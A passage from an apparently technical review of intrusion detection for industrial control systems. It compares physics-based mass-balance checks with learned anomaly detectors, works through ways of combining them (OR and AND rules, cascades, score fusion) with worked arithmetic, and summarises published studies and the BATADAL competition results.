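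The researchers had also tried calculating physics-based features, quantities that express what they already knew about the grid, and giving those to the learning program. Letting the network infer the laws from the readings worked better. This is the strongest published claim that learning can make physical knowledge unnecessary, but the result has limits. Ferragut and colleagues compared two ways of preparing data for a learned detector, so their comparison doesn't cover a hybrid detector, which would keep a separate physics-based check. A simulator can also produce as many load conditions as the network needs, while a real plant may spend months in only a few. The false alarm rate can't be calculated from the 99% accuracy figure alone, because accuracy counts normal and falsified readings together.

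### Learned detectors in 2026

By 2026, researchers had a wide choice of detectors that train on normal data alone. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them on SWaT in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They also trained the detectors on contaminated data, adding up to one attack reading for every ten normal ones. Four of the eleven are described below. The local outlier factor compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data.

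| Detector | F1 | Attack data missed | Training time | Largest F1 loss from contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 20% | 140 s | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 14% | 37 s | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 20% | 117 s | 0.30 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 31% | 1.5 s | 0.05 |

The neural detectors did well, but a much simpler method matched them and PCA was not far behind. The scores aren't strictly comparable. The researchers divided the readings at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, which is the flaw Müller and colleagues found in earlier studies. The LSTM autoencoder was tested on a later stretch of the recording, which is harder, but its score counts windows of 30 readings instead of single ones. GeCo's F1 on SWaT was 0.86, again under different rules, so these figures don't show which approach is better.

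The neural networks did worse in Blakely's experiment. He tested eleven detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, altering the data to imitate attacks. He allowed each detector about three false alarms a day, assuming it made a decision every 30 seconds. On the sodium loop, neither the autoencoder nor the LSTM forecaster flagged more than 12% of the altered readings in any of the nine kinds of attack. In seven of the nine, at least one of four simpler methods, including PCA, flagged every altered reading.

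Those simpler methods also learn from normal data, so the result is evidence against neural networks more than against learning. In one of the seven attacks, Blakely moved related signals together, preserving the physical relations between them. At least one simpler detector caught every altered reading, which supports the argument that a physically possible state can still be unusual. But the shifts were often large, and a more patient intruder could make smaller ones.

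No detector caught replayed readings on either process, compared with 99% at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge grid had varied loads, but the real plant ran steadily for almost the whole recording, so its old readings probably looked much like new ones. Blakely's comparison has its own biases, because he didn't tune the detectors to either process, compared four simpler methods with two neural ones, and tested on periods that were also in the training data, an overlap that may have affected some detectors more than others.

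### Attacks missing from the training data

Recorded attacks are scarce, and an intruder needn't repeat an old one. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested whether supervised classifiers can detect kinds of attack they weren't trained on. They used a random forest, an SVM and an LSTM network that had scored well on data from a small gas pipeline testbed. The data contain 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data and then tested the classifiers on it.

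The two models often missed attacks from categories they had not trained on. The random forest's recall for commands that change control settings fell from 97.8% to 2.2%, and the LSTM network's recall for commands that switch equipment to a different state fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Both models still caught nearly all the attacks in one category without training on it, apparently because those attacks used message codes that otherwise appeared only in another category of attack.

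Three of the attack types inserted random pressure readings. Two sent absurd values, such as 0 or a 32-digit number, and the classifiers recognised them even without training on that type. The third mostly sent values within the pipeline's normal range, and recall dropped sharply when the researchers left it out of the training data. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mainly learned signatures of particular attacks rather than how the pipeline normally behaves.

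They tested only three classifiers on one simple pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve, so the size of the drop may differ with other classifiers or systems. But the finding undermines confidence in high detection rates from any study that trains and tests on the same kinds of attack, including the studies by Junejo and Yau and by Ozay and colleagues.

Autoencoders and forecasters don't need attack data for training, since they learn from normal data, which every working plant produces. Ozbek and colleagues trained their detectors this way, but then used labelled attacks to choose the alarm thresholds. A plant without recorded attacks would have to choose them some other way. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a neural detector that analyses the frequencies in sensor signals, sets its threshold so that 99% of a separate set of normal data stays below it. About 1% of later normal operation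 should then raise an alarm, provided it resembles the data used to set the threshold.

### When normal operation changes

Later operation may not resemble the training data. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) converted the residuals of five detectors to a common scale and set a threshold for each that 99% of the normal training data stayed below. On SWaT's later recording, four learned detectors each flagged between 78% and 80% of normal operation, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. The researchers didn't establish what had changed in the plant.

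Three of the four learned detectors still had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.85. Their residuals were usually larger during attacks than in normal operation, but had risen so much in both cases that the old threshold was useless.

One remedy is to keep updating the detector's model of normal behavior, and Junejo and Yau count easy updating among the advantages of learning. Shi and colleagues tried this by recalculating the normal range of the residuals every hour from a recent 12-hour window, pausing when alarms were frequent. On WADI, this raised one detector's AUC from 0.45 to 0.79. But it made detection worse elsewhere, lowering GeCo's AUC on SWaT from 0.89 to 0.52. If an attack lasts long enough, its data can enter the window and become part of the normal range.

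Across 15 combinations of detector and data set, the average AUC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 when the researchers updated every detector. It rose to 0.809 when they updated only the detectors whose residuals had stayed high for most of the recording. This rule requires no labelled attacks, but they applied it using the whole recording, whereas an operator would have to decide as the data arrived.

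Retraining carries a similar risk. In experiments by Ozbek and colleagues, adding one attack reading to the training data for every hundred normal ones cut the LSTM autoencoder's F1 from 0.88 to 0.44. PCA's F1 fell by at most 0.05, even at ten times that rate. An operator who expects to retrain often might therefore prefer PCA, even though it scores lower on clean data.

### What the operator sees

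Wolsing and colleagues object that heavy use of machine learning makes alarms hard to interpret. With an autoencoder, engineers can at least see which readings it reconstructed poorly. But in the two-input example, its reconstructions of the correct pump speed and the false flow reading are both off by 0.30, so the operator learns that the two readings disagree but not which one to distrust. Least squares had the same problem at the pipe junction, but there an engineer could name the relation that had failed. In a network with dozens of inputs, the error can spread to many sensors, with no written equation connecting them.

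Some learned detectors are easier to interpret than others. Junejo and Yau note that a decision tree translates into if-then rules, though a forest of 200 trees is much harder to follow. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses attention, the weights a network gives to different inputs, to explain how events in the plant are connected. These weights can direct an engineer to the right group of sensors, but they only show what the network relied on. The engineer still has to find out whether a valve has failed or someone has falsified its signal.

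## The case for using both

A mass balance can't detect false tank readings that are consistent with one another, and a learned detector may accept readings that are physically impossible. Advocates of hybrid detectors argue that these weaknesses differ enough for each method to make up for the other's.

Ruben and colleagues argue that state estimation and learned detectors are complementary in power grids. State estimation compares measurements from across the grid, but only one snapshot at a time. *Deep Learning based Covert Attack Identification for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) makes the same criticism of the steady-state equations behind it. A learned detector can draw on the grid's history as loads and generation change. However, some physical models also track change over time, such as a tank's mass balance, and Ruben and colleagues' own learned detector compares each snapshot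 with the mean and spread of past ones, regardless of their order.

Other researchers claim further benefits. According to *Poster: Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection* (2022), combining specialised detectors should catch a wider range of attacks and reduce false alarms. Bozdal (2023), in *Security through Digital Twin-Based Intrusion Detection*, adds that a physical model needs little training data, locates the component under attack and makes alarms explainable. He modelled SWaT's first tank with a mass balance and fitted two correction factors to about seven hours of normal readings, which raised the correlation between the modelled and real levels from 0.82 to 0.9999. His system has no separate learned detector, so it isn't a hybrid detector in the sense used here. Boerjan, Schivo and Maathuis (2025), in *Hybrid Modelling for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*,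 hope that combining expert knowledge with learning will make detection traceable and adaptable, though their expert knowledge consists of diagrams of possible attacks on a railway, not physics. Some researchers also hope to tell faults from attacks.

Each of these benefits needs its own argument. A system could explain its alarms better without catching a single extra attack.

### What each method can catch

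Detection depends on whether the data break a physical relation and whether they depart from the patterns the machine-learning detector has learned. The invented town tank gives an example of all four combinations.

| | Data look unusual | Data look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Data break the mass balance** | The level reading sticks at 3 metres while the pump runs and the flow meters show a net gain. Either method can catch this. | The reported level rises 0.75 metres in an hour, as it does on a warm evening when the town uses more water. But the flow meters show that it should have risen 1 metre. Only the physics-based check catches this. |
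| **Data satisfy the mass balance** | An intruder raises the pump's stopping point from 4 to 4.8 metres. All the readings are true, but the level has never been so high. Only the learned detector catches this. | The level and both flows show a normal evening while the real tank overflows. Neither method can catch this. |

A learned detector can miss the warm-evening attack even though it has seen the flows and the level together thousands of times. One explanation, from *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), is that learned detectors mainly capture the largest variations in the data, which in a water network come from daily demand and pump switching. The level in the town's tank moves steadily between 2 and 4 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.58 metres. An error of 0.25 metres is less than half of that standard deviation, but it is 12.5 standard deviations of the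 mass-balance residual at the noise level assumed earlier. A learned detector could also find the mass-balance relation, but it is not guaranteed to give it enough weight.

To catch attacks like the raised stopping point, some physics-based systems, including Bozdal's, also check control rules, such as the rule that the inlet valve must close at a certain level. His system still missed one of nine attacks, in which the intruder stopped the tank's outflow by switching off a pump while the plant was in a stable state. Switching off the pump did not violate conservation of water, so a check based on that law would not detect it.

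No combination of the two detectors can catch the attack in the last cell, because both receive the same data as on a normal evening. One attack in the BATADAL test set comes close to this. The intruder alters a tank's level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the operators stays in its normal range. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tried six statistical and neural detectors and two versions of their own physics-based one, and none raised an alarm for more than 23% of the attack's duration. The defender needs other data, such as readings from a second level gauge, network records or a visual check of the tank.

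An attack's cell also depends on the plant's instruments. Computing the tank's mass balance, for example, requires an outlet meter. Nijsse and colleagues cite an audit of SWaT in which relations mined from data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. They attribute such misses to stages without the necessary meters and to changes too small to distinguish from noise. GeCo later detected 31 with different mined relations, so detection also depends on which relations are used.

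A detector can also miss an attack that it could in principle detect. Shi and colleagues point out that detection can fail because of the model, the data that define normal residuals, or the rules that turn residuals into alarms. The table therefore shows the most a combination could achieve.

### Either alarm or both

The system can combine the detectors' alarms in two simple ways. It can raise an alarm when either detector does (the OR rule) or only when both do (the AND rule).

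Suppose, for illustration, that the physics-based check catches 60% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal time windows, while the learned detector catches 70% and raises a false alarm in 2%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of attacks, so the OR rule catches 88%. Its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. The AND rule catches 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%.

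If one window in 10,000 contains an attack, a million windows produce these results:

| | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based check alone | 60 | 9,999 | 0.60% |
| Learned detector alone | 70 | 19,998 | 0.35% |
| OR rule | 88 | 29,797 | 0.29% |
| AND rule | 42 | 200 | 17% |

The OR rule therefore delivers the wider range of attacks and the AND rule the fewer false alarms. Neither delivers both.

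Most of the alarms are false because attacks are rare. Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer network that has two intrusions and produces a million log records a day. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, he expects most people to lose faith in a detector by the time half its alarms are false.

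By that standard, even the AND rule fails. The assumed attack rate is also generous, since with one-minute windows it amounts to an attack every week. At a plant attacked once a year, only 0.4% of the AND rule's alarms would be real. But the rule would produce only two false alarms a week, which a small crew could probably investigate, while the OR rule would produce 43 a day. The number of alarms may matter as much to a waterworks as the share that are real.

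Part of the OR rule's gain over the learned detector, from 70% to 88%, also comes from accepting more false alarms. An operator who will tolerate a false alarm rate of 2.98% could instead lower the learned detector's threshold and use it alone. If it then caught 75% of attacks, the physics-based check would account for 13 of the 18 percentage points gained.

### When the two miss the same attacks

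All these figures assume that the detectors err independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". Experiments showed that programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs, although engineers had hoped they would fail independently. Using several versions still helped, but less than it would have if the failures had been independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, adds that the actual dependence is hard to measure.

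Littlewood and Strigini apply the same mathematics to intrusion detectors. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the physics-based check misses a particular attack *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that the learned detector misses it. If the detectors err independently on any one attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_x P(x)\,a(x)\,b(x) = Q_A Q_B + \operatorname{cov}(a, b).$$

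Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next attack is *x*, and *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are the average miss rates, 0.4 and 0.3 in the illustration. The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other, and negative when they are easier for the other.

Suppose half the attacks are crude and half are subtle. Both detectors catch every crude attack, but the physics-based check catches only 20% of the subtle ones and the learned detector 40%. Their overall detection rates are still 60% and 70%. If their misses are independent within the subtle group, 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of subtle attacks escape both detectors, or 24% of all attacks. The OR rule therefore catches 76% of attacks, instead of the 88% it would catch if misses were independent across all attacks.

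Suppose instead that half the attacks break a physical relation and the other half satisfy the physics but look unusual. The physics-based check catches all of the first half and 20% of the second, while the learned detector catches 40% of the first half and all of the second. Their overall detection rates are again 60% and 70%, but the OR rule now catches every attack.

At the other extreme, the learned detector catches every attack that the physics-based check does. The OR rule then catches 70%, the same as the learned detector alone, and the physics-based check adds only false alarms. The overlap helps the AND rule, which catches 60% instead of 42%.

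The detectors' false alarms can also overlap. If a pump starting up sets off both detectors, the AND rule's false alarm rate could be as high as 1%, fifty times the figure in the table, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

Combining the two methods widens the range of attacks detected only if they miss different attacks, and only experiments can establish whether they do. There is reason to expect some overlap, since both usually use data from the same sensors. Littlewood and Strigini draw on models that predict that shared inputs make failures coincide. They recommend measuring detection separately for each type of attack, and warn that the two best detectors may not make the best pair.

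Evidence from ordinary computer security suggests that pairing detectors works better when they use different sources of information. Algaith, Elia and colleagues (*Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2017) tested 36 pairs of detectors against attacks on web applications. Pairs that monitored different things, such as database queries and network traffic, did better overall than pairs that monitored the same thing. A physics-based check and a learned detector that both read tank levels use different methods but the same source of information.

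### Cost, false alarms and redundancy

A second detector needs its own computing power and upkeep. When the town replaces its pump, someone has to refit the mass balance and retrain the learned detector, and the OR rule may be unusable until both are done. In Shi and colleagues' test on SWaT, four learned detectors flagged most of later normal operation, so an OR rule that paired GeCo with any of them would have raised false alarms most of the time. An AND rule would have kept false alarms at or below GeCo's low rate, but it stops working if either detector stops detecting attacks.

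Building the physics-based check now takes less work. In PIA, a language model proposes physical relations for the plant and tests them against recordings of normal operation. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, this took just over three minutes for BATADAL. The finished detector is a fixed set of about twenty equations and no longer uses the language model. The tests against data matter, because F1 fell by 0.28 when the model wrote the relations from the plant's description alone.

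A system can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one detector to agree, but not all of them. *One IDS is not Enough! Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection* (Wolsing, Kus and colleagues, 2023) combined eight detectors on SWaT, ranging from simple range checks to a neural network. Raising an alarm when any detector did caught 33 of the 36 attacks, with 160 false alarms. Requiring at least two detectors to agree caught 30 attacks with 68 false alarms, and requiring all eight caught four attacks with no false alarms.

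Part of the difficulty was that one detector may react at the start of an attack and another only once the damage builds up, so their alarms never coincide. The researchers extended the alarms of two detectors by a minute and ignored very brief alarms from two others. Requiring at least two alarms then caught 29 attacks with 15 false alarms. They chose these adjustments after studying the alarms on the same recording, so the improvement would probably be smaller at a new plant.

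The most serious objection to using both is that one good detector could make the other redundant. On BATADAL's seven test attacks, PIA with Claude Opus 5.5 reached an F1 of 0.88, against 0.50 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. Those six often detected the start of an attack but stopped detecting it once the intruder concealed its effects. On the four concealed attacks other than the nearly invisible one, none of them kept the alarm on for more than 36% of any attack, while PIA kept it on for 82% to 99%. PIA found all seven attacks in four of five runs and six in the other. Adding a learned detector under an OR rule, where either detector can raise the alarm, could therefore have caught at most one more attack in one run.

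This is strong evidence of redundancy on these data, but BATADAL suits a physics-based check. Its intruders falsified some readings and left related ones alone, creating the kind of contradiction that physical relations expose. In Ferragut and colleagues' power-grid study, by contrast, learning the physics worked better than supplying it. Whether a second detector is worth adding probably depends on the plant, the attacks and how well built the first one is.

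### Explaining alarms and recognising faults

A physics-based check that catches no additional attacks may still be worth having for its explanations. When a learned detector raises an alarm and the first tank's mass balance fails at the same time, the engineer knows which instruments to inspect. In every PIA run with Claude Opus 5.5, the relation that triggered each detection involved the component under attack. Bozdal's system gives its checks scores of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and adds up the scores of those that fail, so the total shows which checks failed. For example, a total of 1.25 means that the first and third did.

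If only the learned detector raises an alarm, the readings agree with one another, so either the plant really is in an unusual state or someone has falsified several signals consistently. The operator loses this information if the system merges the detectors' outputs into one number. Wolsing and colleagues warn that combining detectors can make it harder to work out why an alarm went off.

Telling faults from attacks is harder. Boerjan and colleagues complain that most studies treat every anomaly as hostile. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) argues for separating faults from attacks on both economic and psychological grounds. A waterworks that mistakes an attack for a leak may send a plumber while the intruder still controls the pump. But alarms from both detectors don't show which has occurred, because a leak can set off both.

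A physical model alone can sometimes distinguish an attack from a fault. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Roy and Dey, 2023) starts from the fact that false commands can disturb a plant only in ways its actuators allow. Suppose a pump moves water from an upper tank to a lower one of the same size. A false command to run the pump lowers the upper level and raises the lower one by the same amount, while a leak in the upper tank lowers only the upper level. If the unexplained changes in the upper and lower levels are −0.90 and +0.80 metres, they lie 0.07 metres from the nearest pattern the pump could cause and 0.80 metres from the nearest pattern a leak could cause. The pump is the closer match, so the method would classify this as an attack.

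A pump that jams in the "on" position would cause the same changes as the false command, and Roy and Dey prove that their method can't distinguish an attack from a fault that has the same effects. They assume that the sensor readings are genuine and that the designers know how each fault would disturb the plant. They tested the method on one simulated fault and one simulated attack.

To find out whether the pump jammed or an intruder controlled it, an engineer would look at the commands it received. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) takes this approach for small power sources such as solar installations, linking physical measurements to computer records in five case studies. Müller and colleagues likewise trained classifiers to recognise both attacks and faults from combined network and process data. Both studies use evidence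 from computers and the network that a hybrid detector reading only levels and flows doesn't have.

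## Which component should have the last word?

The OR and AND rules give the physics-based check and the learned detector equal weight. Many published systems instead run one detector on what the other has flagged, or feed the results of one into the other. The final decision maker is the component whose output determines whether an alarm goes off. The choice of that component matters most when the two detectors disagree. If the town tank's mass balance fails on an evening that otherwise looks ordinary, some designs raise an alarm and others discard the evidence.

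### Physics first, then a learned detector

In a cascade, the detectors work in series, and the second examines what the first has flagged or passed. If the physics-based check comes first and the learned detector confirms its alarms, the steps are as follows:

1. The physics-based check computes the residuals from the latest readings.
2. If the residuals stay below a threshold, the system moves on to the next readings.
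3. If they exceed it, the learned detector examines the same readings.
4. An alarm goes off only if the learned detector also classes them as abnormal.

The learned detector can remove false alarms that come from flaws in the physical model. For example, a model based on SWaT's manual is briefly wrong whenever the slow inlet valve opens, and a detector that has learned from many openings can dismiss those residuals. But the detector can also dismiss a real attack, such as the false level reading on a warm evening.

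In *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (Asefi, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2022), physical tests detect anomalies in a power grid, and a learned classifier then identifies their type. A chi-squared test first checks for gross measurement errors. False data that fit the grid's equations pass this test, as does a genuine sudden change in load, because both correspond to a possible state of the grid. The next test therefore compares two estimates of each voltage and phase angle, one from the current measurements alone and one that also uses a forecast from earlier states. If they differ by at least six times the standard error of the second estimate, the system registers an anomaly.

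A load change and an attack can look alike at this point, so a classifier, trained on simulated examples of both, labels the event. On a 14-bus grid, all four classifiers tested scored above 98% when the event affected only one bus or one estimated quantity. That figure measures only the labelling, so it doesn't count attacks that get past both physical tests and never reach the classifier. If the classifier labels an attack as a load change, the operator receives a harmless explanation for it.

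### A learned detector first, then physics

In the reverse order, the learned detector first flags unusual readings, and the physics-based check then tests whether they violate a physical relation. If they don't, the system drops the alarm.

A rule-based check could help with events that are rare but harmless. In *Cyberattack Detection using Deep Generative Models with Variational Inference*, Chandy, Rasekh and colleagues (2018) trained a variational autoencoder on a year of normal data from the simulated C-Town network. This type of neural network estimates how probable a set of readings is. In the three-month test period, it flagged with high confidence one day on which there was no attack. Pump PU6 had started at 11 p.m. and run for three hours, its only use in those three months. It had run for 16 of the 8,760 hours in the training year. The researchers point out that such operations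 are often planned and may break no operating rule, so a rule-based check could correct the false alarm.

But the same step would also discard alarms for many of the attacks that the learned detector was added to catch. False data that satisfy the mass balance but look unusual would trigger the learned detector and then pass the physics-based check, so the alarm would be dropped. A designer can still catch some of these attacks, such as the raised stopping point, by adding control rules to the physical stage.

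Putting physics second can also save computing time, because a full hydraulic simulation then has to run only when something already looks wrong.

### What the first stage throws away

In either order, an attack raises an alarm only if the first detector flags it and the second confirms it. The detection rate of the cascade is therefore

$$P(\text{alarm}) = P(\text{first flags}) \times P(\text{second confirms} \mid \text{first flags}) \le P(\text{first flags}),$$

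where all the probabilities refer to attacks. Improving the second detector can't lift the cascade above the detection rate of the first.

Chandy and colleagues happened to test both halves of such a cascade separately. They simulated three attacks on C-Town's pump controls and ran rule checks and the autoencoder on the same data. The rule checks, which covered tank limits, pump rules, a mass balance for the whole system and the pressures around the pumps, caught two of the attacks. In the third, a pump started before its tank had drained to the proper level. The rules allowed this combination because the tank could already have been refilling between two hourly readings. The autoencoder's output dropped clearly during all three attacks. If the rules had come first and the autoencoder had only confirmed their alarms, the cascade would have missed the third attack.

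The formula also shows that the order of the detectors matters less than the debate suggests. If both have fixed thresholds, examine the same readings and don't use each other's results, an alarm requires both to react, whichever runs first. Either order therefore amounts to the AND rule, with the 42% detection rate from the earlier illustration, and only the amount of computing differs.

Order starts to matter when designers tune each detector for its position, usually by making the first stage very sensitive. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* (2026), which deals with power transmission faults, picks the first-stage threshold with the highest precision among those that meet a minimum detection rate. In the earlier illustration, suppose a lower threshold raises the physics-based check's detection rate from 60% to 90% and its false alarm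 rate from 1% to 10%. If the learned detector still catches 70% of attacks and flags 2% of normal windows, and the two detectors' errors are independent, the cascade catches 63% of attacks, slightly fewer than the learned detector alone, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the learned detector's.

Designers can also train the second stage only on cases the first has flagged. The second stage then has a narrower task, such as telling slow valves from attacks, but it may need labelled examples of attacks.

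Some cascades send the second detector only the readings that the first did not flag. Either detector can then raise an alarm, as with the OR rule.

### Side by side, with one score

Score fusion avoids an early yes-or-no decision. Both detectors examine every reading and produce a number. The system converts the numbers to a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation in normal operation, merges them and compares the result with one threshold. Ruben and colleagues fuse scores in their work on power grids. A simple form is the weighted average

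$$s = w\,s_P + (1-w)\,s_L,$$

where *s*<sub>P</sub> is the physics-based score, *s*<sub>L</sub> is the learned one and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Neither detector is the final decision maker here, although a weight close to 0 or 1 in effect makes one of them so.

Fusion can detect an attack that leaves only weak evidence in each detector. Suppose each score follows a standard normal distribution in normal operation, and each detector alone raises an alarm when its score exceeds 3. If the scores are independent, their average varies less than either score, and a threshold of 2.12 gives the same false alarm rate as one detector alone. Two scores of 2.5 now raise an alarm, although neither would alone. But if the physics-based score is 4 and the learned score is 0, the average is only 2 and there is no alarm. Averaging is therefore a poor choice for attacks that only one detector can pick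 up. Taking the larger of the two scores would catch this attack, but this is the same as the OR rule.

Scores put on a common scale can also stop being comparable. If normal operation changes and the learned detector's scores rise permanently, as happened to four learned detectors on SWaT, the average may stay above the threshold regardless of the physical residual. A higher AUC doesn't rule this out. Shi and colleagues held a detector's residuals fixed and found that a scoring rule could rank attacks above normal operation more reliably and still miss its intended false alarm rate. An operator who adopts a fused score therefore has to check its false alarms separately from its AUC.

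### Residuals as inputs

Another option is to use the physical model only to calculate residuals. A learned detector then uses the residuals, often together with other data, to decide whether there is an intrusion. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) calls this pairing "an increasingly common and pragmatic compromise".

The arrangement discards no information early, and it can treat the same residual differently in different circumstances. A classifier that receives the valve's state and the tank's residual can learn to ignore an imbalance of a few seconds after the valve starts to move and to flag the same imbalance at any other time. A single threshold set high enough to allow the imbalance after the valve moves would allow it all day.

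In principle, a flexible classifier that receives both residuals and readings could imitate any of the other arrangements, since it could learn rules such as "raise an alarm whenever this residual exceeds 0.1 metres". But it may not learn that rule from a few recorded attacks. It may give little weight to a residual that hardly changed during training, even if an engineer would regard any change as alarming. If it is trained on labelled attacks, it may also miss new kinds of attack, as the classifiers tested by Kus and colleagues did.

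*A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition* (Aftabi, Li and Ramanan, 2023) uses three sources of evidence for a network of power stations. An autoencoder describes how readings from different places relate to one another, an LSTM describes how they change over time, and state estimation supplies the physics. Another neural network uses all three to identify and locate an attack or equipment fault. The method is meant to catch an intruder who has taken over one station and made its readings look normal. The attack still affects neighbouring stations, but the signs there are faint, which is a reason to pool the evidence before deciding. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) also feeds violations of physical relations to a neural network, but for water networks.

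### Physics as a penalty during training

Physical equations can also influence a learned detector before it ever sees live data. Training a forecaster or autoencoder means adjusting its weights, written *θ*, to reduce a number called the loss. Adding a physical penalty gives the loss this general form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{y}_k - y_k \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert g(\hat{y}_k) \rVert^2.$$

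Here *y*<sub>k</sub> is a recorded set of readings and *ŷ*<sub>k</sub> is the network's estimate of it. The first term is the usual average error. The function *g* measures how far the estimate violates the physical equations and is zero if it satisfies them. The weight *λ* sets how heavily to penalize a violation.

Suppose the flow meters imply that the town tank rose by 0.30 metres, but noise in the level sensor made the recorded rise 0.32. Ordinary training pulls the network's estimate towards 0.32. With the penalty added, the loss for this reading is smallest at 0.31 when *λ* is 1 and at 0.305 when *λ* is 3. The penalty keeps the network from learning the noise and can guide it in conditions that the recordings hardly cover. According to the technical report on energy systems, building equations into the model in this way improves data efficiency and generalisation.

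If the equation is wrong, for example because it leaves out a leak, the penalty pulls the estimates away from how the plant behaves. More accurate estimates of normal operation also don't guarantee better detection. Shi and colleagues adapted a neural detector that had no physical penalty, reducing its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 or rose to 0.593, depending on how they defined the normal range of its residuals.

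After training, the equations are no longer used, and detection depends on the learned model alone. Unless the designer also keeps a physics-based check running, the result isn't a hybrid detector in the sense used here, and the operator has no separate physical alarm to consult if the network has learned the equations badly.

### Seven entries on the same data

The BATADAL competition of 2017 came closest to trying these arrangements side by side. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. The teams received the two training recordings and the computer model of the network, but not the water demand at its junctions. The organisers had fully labelled only one of the seven attacks in the training data. The teams had to report when attacks began and ended in a test recording of 2,089 hours. It contained seven attacks,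 lasting 30 to 100 hours each and 407 hours in total. Intruders changed control settings, switched pumps on or falsified tank levels, and in several attacks they also concealed the effects.

The organisers scored speed and accuracy equally:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{\text{delay}_i}{\text{duration}_i}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}\right).$$

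The true positive rate (TPR) is the detection rate, counted in hours, and the true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the false alarm rate. A missed attack counts as a delay equal to the attack's full duration. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.25, while one that raises an alarm constantly scores 0.75 because it gets a perfect score for speed and one half for accuracy. The organisers accepted this bias because they considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

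Two teams built cascades. Chandy's team first checked whether the data broke physical or operating rules, then used a deep generative model of the kind described above to confirm the flagged events. Pasha, Kc and Somasundaram (2017), in *An Approach to Detect the Cyber-Physical Attack on Water Distribution System*, linked three modules with logical statements. One checked the control rules, another looked for departures from statistical patterns, and the third confirmed their findings by estimating quantities such as tank levels and flows from hydraulic relations.

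Housh and Ohar used residuals as inputs. They estimated the water demand at every junction from the reported readings, simulated the network with those demands in EPANET, a standard hydraulic simulator, and classified the differences between simulated and reported values as normal or hostile. Their method also had a learned part, although Taormina and colleagues call it the only model-based entry. Housh and Ohar's paper, *Model Based Approach for Cyber-Physical Attacks Detection in Water Distribution Systems* (2017), describes combining hydraulic rules with machine learning for complex attacks that the rules alone can't fully identify.

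The other four teams relied on data:

- Abokifa's team looked for outliers in single sensors, used a neural network to find readings that were unusual in context, and used PCA to find anomalies across many sensors.
- Giacomoni's team also developed rule checks, but its official result came from PCA.
- Brentan's team trained neural networks to forecast tank levels in each district and watched for abrupt changes in the forecast errors.
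- Aghashahi's team trained a random forest on labelled attacks.

The table gives the results in order of *S*. The F1 scores follow from the published hourly counts.

| Team | Attacks detected, of 7 | Attack hours flagged, of 407 | False alarm hours, of 1,682 | S | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housh and Ohar | 7 | 388 | 5 | 0.970 | 0.97 |
| Abokifa | 7 | 375 | 69 | 0.949 | 0.88 |
| Giacomoni | 7 | 341 | 5 | 0.927 | 0.91 |
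| Brentan | 6 | 362 | 45 | 0.894 | 0.89 |
| Chandy | 7 | 349 | 541 | 0.802 | 0.54 |
| Pasha | 7 | 134 | 14 | 0.773 | 0.48 |
| *Permanent alarm* | 7 | 407 | 1,682 | 0.750 | 0.33 |
| Aghashahi | 3 | 161 | 195 | 0.534 | 0.42 |

(The organisers' text gives Brentan's team 0.896, but the two halves of its score average 0.894.)

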